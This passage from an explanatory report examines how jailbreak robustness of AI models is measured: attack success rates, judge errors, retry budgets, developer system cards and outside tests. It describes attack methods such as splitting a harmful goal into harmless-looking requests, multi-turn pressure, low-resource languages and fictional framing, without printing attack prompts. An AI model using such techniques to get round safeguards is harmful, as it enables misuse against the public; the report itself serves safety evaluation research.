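Keeping test prompts secret also limits outside research. AdvBench is public, so Fu and colleagues could split its requests, and Golchin and Wetter could count its near-duplicates. Outsiders can't examine MLCommons' disguised prompts in the same way, or check whether they still ask for the original harm, which was the main doubt about Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests. JailbreakBench, by contrast, requires researchers to publish their attack prompts.

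Controlled access is a reasonable compromise, as long as people with no stake in the results use it. Their independence matters here because one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models. MLCommons could also list which of the 17 mechanisms it tests, without releasing any prompts. The list would give developers a little more to train against, but readers could see whether the benchmark includes splitting harmful intent across instructions.

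### What Anthropic and OpenAI test before release

Developers test their own models and describe the tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

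Anthropic reports results for single requests and conversations separately, which is useful because the two can differ. In its September 2026 card, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it adds on its own website. The model might therefore do worse for a business that doesn't use those instructions, much as GPT-4.1 did without the safety reminder in Fu and colleagues' test.

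Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable, which is open to everyone, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate for Fable in those areas therefore wouldn't apply to Mythos.

According to Mowshowitz's chapter-by-chapter review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the 5.2 models has separate chapters on harmlessness and on safety in agent tasks. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are in a third chapter, on alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct more than its response to harmful users. The mention of outside testers therefore doesn't show that they tested refusals.

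OpenAI's test coverage seems to vary from one release to the next. The headings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list tests with challenging prompts, agent tasks, fixed jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, has a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for safe responses in agent tasks. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a heading for safe responses in agent tasks but none for multi-turn jailbreaks. None of the safety and robustness headings in the three documents mention split requests, though a test can cover more than its heading suggests.

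For the newest models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers safeguards as part of its assessment of severe risks from biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that two sections of that assessment deal with resistance to jailbreaks.

A multi-turn test doesn't necessarily include split requests. A user could ask for a surprise party in the first message, then argue with the chatbot for ten more. Or the user could spend eleven messages on the cake, the music and the chairs without ever mentioning a party. Both conversations are multi-turn, but only the second tests whether the chatbot can recognise an unstated goal. Developers could make the distinction clear by reporting the two kinds of conversation separately.

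### How OpenAI's older tests worked

OpenAI introduced a harder set of test conversations after most models had begun to pass its standard set. In its 2025 system cards, it describes the harder set as "highly multiturn". A language model judged whether each response was "not_unsafe", meaning that it contained nothing OpenAI's rules prohibit. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it expected lower scores on this set because it had deliberately made it more challenging.

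By December 2025, OpenAI was warning that the error rates did not represent ordinary use, because it had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing such cases avoids the saturation that makes older datasets uninformative. It also gives newer models a slight advantage, because some of the old models' failures were presumably due to chance, so even the same models might do better on a second try.

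For its jailbreak test, OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with prompts from an adapted version of StrongREJECT. It removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. One version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the judge. A fixed set of known jailbreaks helps catch this kind of decline, but it can't show how a model would handle other methods.

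### What outside testers found

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, compared versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before the model's release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test of biological misuse, the versions with full safeguards always refused. But an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around it. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even without those filters.

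A tester who tried only the finished product would have recorded perfect refusal throughout and missed the weakness in the model. The updated model's perfect score is less informative than it looks because OpenAI made the change after hearing about the failures. New requests would better test whether the fix works more generally.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models. The success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was 34.74 percentage points lower over several turns. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, so a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how a model behaves in a conversation. These figures don't isolate attacks that split up a harmful goal, because an attacker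 can use several turns without hiding the goal.

The other test estimates what a jailbreak would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that it reliably broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to relate to a real attacker than a refusal rate is. These estimates cover attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but they don't show what it would cost to get the same help through separate, harmless-looking requests.

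## What does an attack success rate tell us, and when can two be compared?

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for GPT-5 vary widely, even for attacks that don't make the harmful request openly. Kothamasu and colleagues found 64.4% on split agent tasks, and Brown and colleagues found 45.3% on split biology questions. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 24.1% to 81.1% for five multi-turn attacks. The tests have different goals, count different things as success and give the attacker different numbers of tries, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 is safer with biology questions than with agent tasks.

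Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. Their argument also helps settle whether tests with explicit requests overstate safety.

### What the rate estimates

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment in a medical trial are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the people in the trial. To call the new treatment better, doctors have to treat the percentages as estimates of what would happen to other patients. They also have to agree that three-year survival is a good basis for comparison, since side effects and cost may matter too. Statisticians call the quantity a figure estimates its estimand.

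Chouldechova and colleagues think that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often compare two different quantities, and that this goes unnoticed because both are called ASR. Medical researchers would make the same mistake if they compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. More people survive two years than three on any treatment, so the comparison wouldn't show which treatment was better, however many patients they had.

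In their account, the estimand of an ASR depends on the goals, the success criterion and the conditions of the attack. The goals are the whole population of harmful requests that the test list represents. The conditions include what the attacker knows, which methods the attacker uses and how many tries count towards one verdict. With one response per goal, the estimand is

α = P(s(LLM(P′), P) = 1).

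Here P is a harmful request drawn at random from the population, P′ is what the attacker sends, and s equals 1 if the response truly meets the success criterion. A tester can't observe s directly, so they use a judge instead.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they are meant to estimate (their estimands) are worth comparing for the claim in question. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, for example, lacks coherence. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures its own estimand well. A trial that recorded every patient who didn't answer the phone as dead would not meet this requirement.

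A tester could measure an attack success rate without error and still learn nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine, for example, a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Poorly chosen test requests can also inflate an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks that had reported an ASR above 80% in that category. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. The high ASR therefore partly reflects answers to prompts that models did not clearly need to refuse.

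Comparisons between types of harm have a related problem, because the prompts in one category may be harder to refuse than those in another. A higher ASR in one category therefore needn't mean that the model is weaker there. This applies to the differences between hazards in the MLCommons benchmark.

### Do explicit requests underestimate the risk?

An ASR on explicit requests and an ASR on split versions of the same requests have different estimands because the attacker does something different. Comparing them can still show what splitting does, provided the model, the underlying requests and the measure of success stay the same. A resilience gap is a comparison of this kind. Fu and colleagues kept the measure the same by scoring every response against the original request, whichever version the model had received. Kothamasu and colleagues checked for the same changes to the software environment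 in both forms of a task. Comparing one model's ASR on explicit requests with another model's ASR on split ones would not show which model is safer.

The explicit ASR underestimates the success rate of attackers who can choose how to ask. In the earlier example, open requests succeed for 2 of 100 goals and split requests for 40. An attacker who tries both will succeed for between 40 and 42 goals, depending on the overlap. The explicit ASR of 2% is therefore too low for this attacker by a factor of at least 20.

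The 2% rate applies to people who ask directly. The overall success rate among people with harmful aims depends on how many of them split their requests. If one in ten does, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. If one in a hundred does, it is about 2.4%. None of the benchmarks measures this share, so their results can't show how far an explicit ASR is from the rate in actual use.

An ASR also counts the goals an attacker achieves, which doesn't measure harm. A twentyfold rise in successes needn't mean twenty times the harm, because the attacker might have achieved some of those goals without the model. This is why some researchers measure misuse uplift. Splitting a request also doesn't always raise the ASR. Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered accuracy on questions the model was willing to answer anyway, so a model that refuses very little could have a higher ASR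 on explicit requests than on split ones.

### More attempts, higher rates

Many tests count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400. This increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the model is equally safe in each case.

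Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

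They then ran a similar test on two Llama 2 models, varying the settings that control how random responses are. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness mostly gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost none, which matters greatly when an attacker can keep trying.

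An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Asking Llama 2 7B the same open question up to 50 times succeeded for 83% of 160 requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so we can't conclude much from how close 83% and 88% are. The 160 requests also include the ten political ones, and some of the successes may be answers to harmless questions.

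The formula is useful as a warning, but it can't convert one ASR into another, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 10 of 100 requests have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other 90 have none. The average chance is still 1%, but 90 attempts per request will succeed for only about 10% of requests instead of 60%. Attempts may also depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, while a model set to give the same response every time will refuse a repeated request on the ninetieth attempt if it refused on the first.

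### Parts, calls and retries

Successes are harder to count when a request is split, because the attacker usually needs every part to succeed. Suppose Maya's brother divides the surprise party into six errands, and each has a 70% chance of getting a useful answer. If he tries each errand once, he gets all six with probability 0.7^6, or about 12%. If he can start all six over up to four times, his chance rises to 47%. If he can instead retry only the errands that fail, up to five tries each, it rises to 99%.

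The last two arrangements both allow up to 30 requests, and the chatbot behaves the same way in both. If a paper gave only the ASR and the maximum number of requests, readers could not explain the difference between 47% and 99%. The tester also has to report the number of parts, the number of tries for each part, and whether a failure ends the plan.

Refusal rates also depend on the number of parts. GPT-5.6 Sol declined at least one step in 16.6% of DecompBench's split tasks. The tasks average six steps, so if refusals were independent, a refusal rate of about 3% per step would produce that figure. Another benchmark might report the per-step rate, which would make the same model look much less cautious.

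The evidence on whether splitting a task into more parts helps the attacker is mixed. Another version of Brown and colleagues' paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that accuracy improved as the number of sub-tasks rose. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend across their seven agents. The results may differ because more sub-questions give an attacker more information, while an agent has more chances to fail when its task has more steps. The DecompBench tasks with more steps may also have been harder to begin with.

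Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller budget. They first ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, the ASR of the attack that had done best fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while the ASR of the one that had done worst barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. The original 57-point gap between them therefore came partly from how much searching each attack did.

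There are also many ways to split the same goal. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests that other versions succeed on, so a developer who defends against only the reported version may leave the model vulnerable to the others. If two ways of splitting each succeed on 40 of 100 goals, an attacker who tries both could succeed on 40 to 80. A benchmark that tests only one split per goal can't narrow that range.

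### One attack, 96.0% or 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models with downloadable weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The third method uses Qwen3-30B as a judge, with the StrongREJECT instructions.

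These are the average ASRs over the three models for three of the attack families, followed by the average for all eight attacks:

| Attack family | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

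The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A translation contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success even though the attacker learns nothing from it.

The third judge was more lenient than the classifier on fictional scenarios, giving them a 37.3% success rate where the classifier gave 0%, so it isn't simply the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual responses, so they can't say which judge was right in such cases. The judges also didn't always assess the same response, because the classifier saw only one, which another model had selected.

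Changing how many attempts each attack got reversed their ranking, even with the same judge. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and one that uses fictional scenarios scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed the fictional-scenario attack five responses instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The fictional-scenario attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack's lower score may reflect fewer starting points as well as fewer responses.

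The fictional scenarios also provide a rough check on the formula for repeated attempts. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each try, at least one of five tries should have succeeded 85% of the time. The actual figure was 66%, as one would expect if some requests were much harder than others.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, its ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions. The team's own informal reading put it at about 42%. Many of the extra successes under keyword matching were probably incoherent text, but even 42% is a substantial rise.

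In tests of split requests, the attacker often gets many calls to the model. If a split attack gets twelve calls and the explicit request gets one, some of the difference in success rate may come from the extra chances. A fairer baseline would be the explicit request sent twelve times.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim statistical significance. The fall from 96.0% to 2.7% is far too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences between the attacks could be. Qwen3-30B also helped create some of the attacks it later judged. The three models are small and mostly old, so the specific rates can't be applied to current products.

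### How often are judges right?

A judge makes two kinds of error, and both affect the ASR. With one response per goal, the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if, for instance, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. A comparison can therefore still be unfair when the same judge is used throughout and has the same overall accuracy on every system.

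They also cite a case in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. Under a rule-based judge, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

The most pessimistic evidence on automated judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four of them with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four models given HarmBench requests, openly or through one of four attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was in the fifties. HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to open requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's.

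However, these responses were unusually hard to judge. To save effort, people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. They rated just 1,437 of the responses they labelled, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The result therefore shows how poorly judges sort doubtful cases, and their accuracy over all responses in an ordinary test would be higher.

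Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results with six judges and two other sets of human labels. The best judge, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. HarmBench's classifier, which did so badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, agreed on 88.3% of the first set.

A judge can agree with people on most responses and still report many false successes. People rated only 73 of the 330 responses in Mu's second set as successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but 35% of the successes it reported were false. Mu's responses also came from older models, and each set of labels came from the developers of one of the six judges.

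The two papers' findings are compatible if a judge's accuracy depends mostly on which responses it has to assess. A published accuracy figure is then a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on a new test. Testers need to check the judge on a sample of responses from their own test, and should do so separately for each model and each kind of attack.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if a judge's errors were independent, a judge with a 1% FPR would wrongly credit an attacker with about 39.5% of goals after 50 failed attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates many responses and keeps the best had the highest reported ASR but the lowest corrected ASR.

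The correction was to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. If the reported ASR is 80% and the precision is 25%, the corrected ASR is 20%. This can lower the ASR too much, because a goal with ten flagged responses is much more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. The paper therefore advises testers to collect several flagged responses for each goal. The correction also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed.

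Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. For some HarmBench requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When Zhang and colleagues used the smaller budget and counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, the attack that had scored 81.1% on GPT-5 scored 11.3% and dropped from first place to third. Requiring three votes will also reject some real successes, so 11.3% may be too low.

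### Judging a goal that arrives in pieces

A judge that sees only one errand from Maya's party should call the answer harmless. An attack success rate based on such verdicts would therefore be close to zero, even if her brother completed the whole plan.

The judge therefore has to assess the combined result against the original goal. This is fairly easy when one response contains everything, as in Fu and colleagues' test, or when the attacker's final answer can be compared with an answer key, as in Brown and colleagues'. DecompBench avoids most of the difficulty because most of its checkpoints inspect the software itself, regardless of how innocent each step looked.

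Text from separate sessions is harder to judge, because somebody has to combine it. Suppose Maya's brother has a guest list, a cake order and a playlist, but no plan for keeping her away from the house. A judge who knows that the goal is a surprise party might mentally fill the gap and see a nearly complete plan, even though her brother might not be able to fill it himself. If a model assembles the pieces instead, the ASR will partly measure that model's skill. A tester can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which elements a successful plan needs and requiring all of them, as DecompBench does with its checkpoints.

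Partial success is also more common when harmful intent is split across instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may refuse the last request in a conversation after giving useful information in earlier turns. One judge will count this as a refusal and another as a success, so testers should state how they count such cases or report partial success separately.

The explicit and split tests may need different judging procedures, which Chouldechova and colleagues' argument allows. They point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada would require one definition but different procedures for English and French. Similarly, a tester could read a single response to an explicit request and inspect the combined result of a split one, as long as the same outcome counts as success in both tests. Both procedures' error rates would need checking, because a difference between them could be mistaken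 for an effect of splitting. Neither Mu's data nor the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover answers assembled from separate sessions.

JADES might be a good starting point. It breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, so it could in principle record which parts of a goal the attacker had obtained. However, Mu tested it only on single responses.

### What to report

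Someone who only wants to show that split requests can get past a model needs one verified example and no ASR at all. For comparisons, the papers recommend much fuller reporting than is usual. Applied to split requests, their main recommendations are these:

- State what the ASR is supposed to estimate: which goals, what kind of attacker and what counts as success.
- Check that answering the original requests would really be harmful. For split versions, check also that the parts add up to the same goal.
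- Say whether the percentage counts responses or goals, whether one success in several tries is enough and whether every part must succeed.
- Give the number of parts, the responses and retries allowed for each, the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping and any calls to other models. If possible, show how the ASR changes with the budget.
- Test the unsplit request on the same model with the same settings and the same number of responses.
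- Report results for several versions of the attack, including different ways of splitting a goal, and not just the best one.
- Identify the judge, its instructions and its threshold, and say what it saw. Compare it with human labels separately for each model and attack.
- Repeat the complete test to see how much the result varies.

Nguyen and colleagues say they don't have all of these records for their own experiments. A tester who can do only one extra thing should probably save every prompt, response and verdict, with the goal each belongs to. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the published data weren't detailed enough to recalculate the ASRs on a common basis.
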